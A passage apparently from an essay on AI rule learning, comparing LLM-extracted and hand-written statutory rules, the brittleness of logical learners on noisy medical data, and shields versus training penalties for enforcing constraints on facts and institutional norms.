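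In the tax experiments, GPT-5 did much better with hand-written translations of the statutes than when it had to translate them itself, although the worked cases it also saw may account for part of the improvement. For long documents, extracting rules takes far less work than writing them by hand. But experts then have to check the extracted rules, which may take much of the effort they saved.

Learned rules are easiest to trust when people can read them, like the rules for calling a doctor that a program derived from five cases. But Amel warns that logical models become brittle when the data contain errors. Suppose one record wrongly says a doctor gave amoxicillin to a patient with a confirmed allergy. A learner that must fit every case will learn a rule that permits this, whereas a classifier with weights will barely change. Some methods can learn rules from noisy data, including one from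 Google DeepMind that Belle and Marcus cite. The Tufts hybrid learned its operators from demonstrations but relied on people for the labels.

How strictly a system should enforce a rule depends on how sure people are of it. Marra and colleagues point out that a wrong or overly strict constraint can make a system worse. A shield with a wrong rule makes the same mistake every time, while a penalty in training lets the data outweigh the rule. Shields are therefore better suited to prohibitions that nobody disputes, with penalties used for less certain rules such as a doctor's rule of thumb.

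The source also matters because facts and norms are established differently. Data can show that an expert is wrong about a fact of the world, such as how blocks move, and Sutton's argument has force there. But someone with the authority to make a rule about refunds or benefits has to state it, however much computing power is available. Past decisions can show how often an airline paid refunds, but not what its policy promised, and a program that learned benefits law from an agency's decisions would also learn the agency's mistakes.
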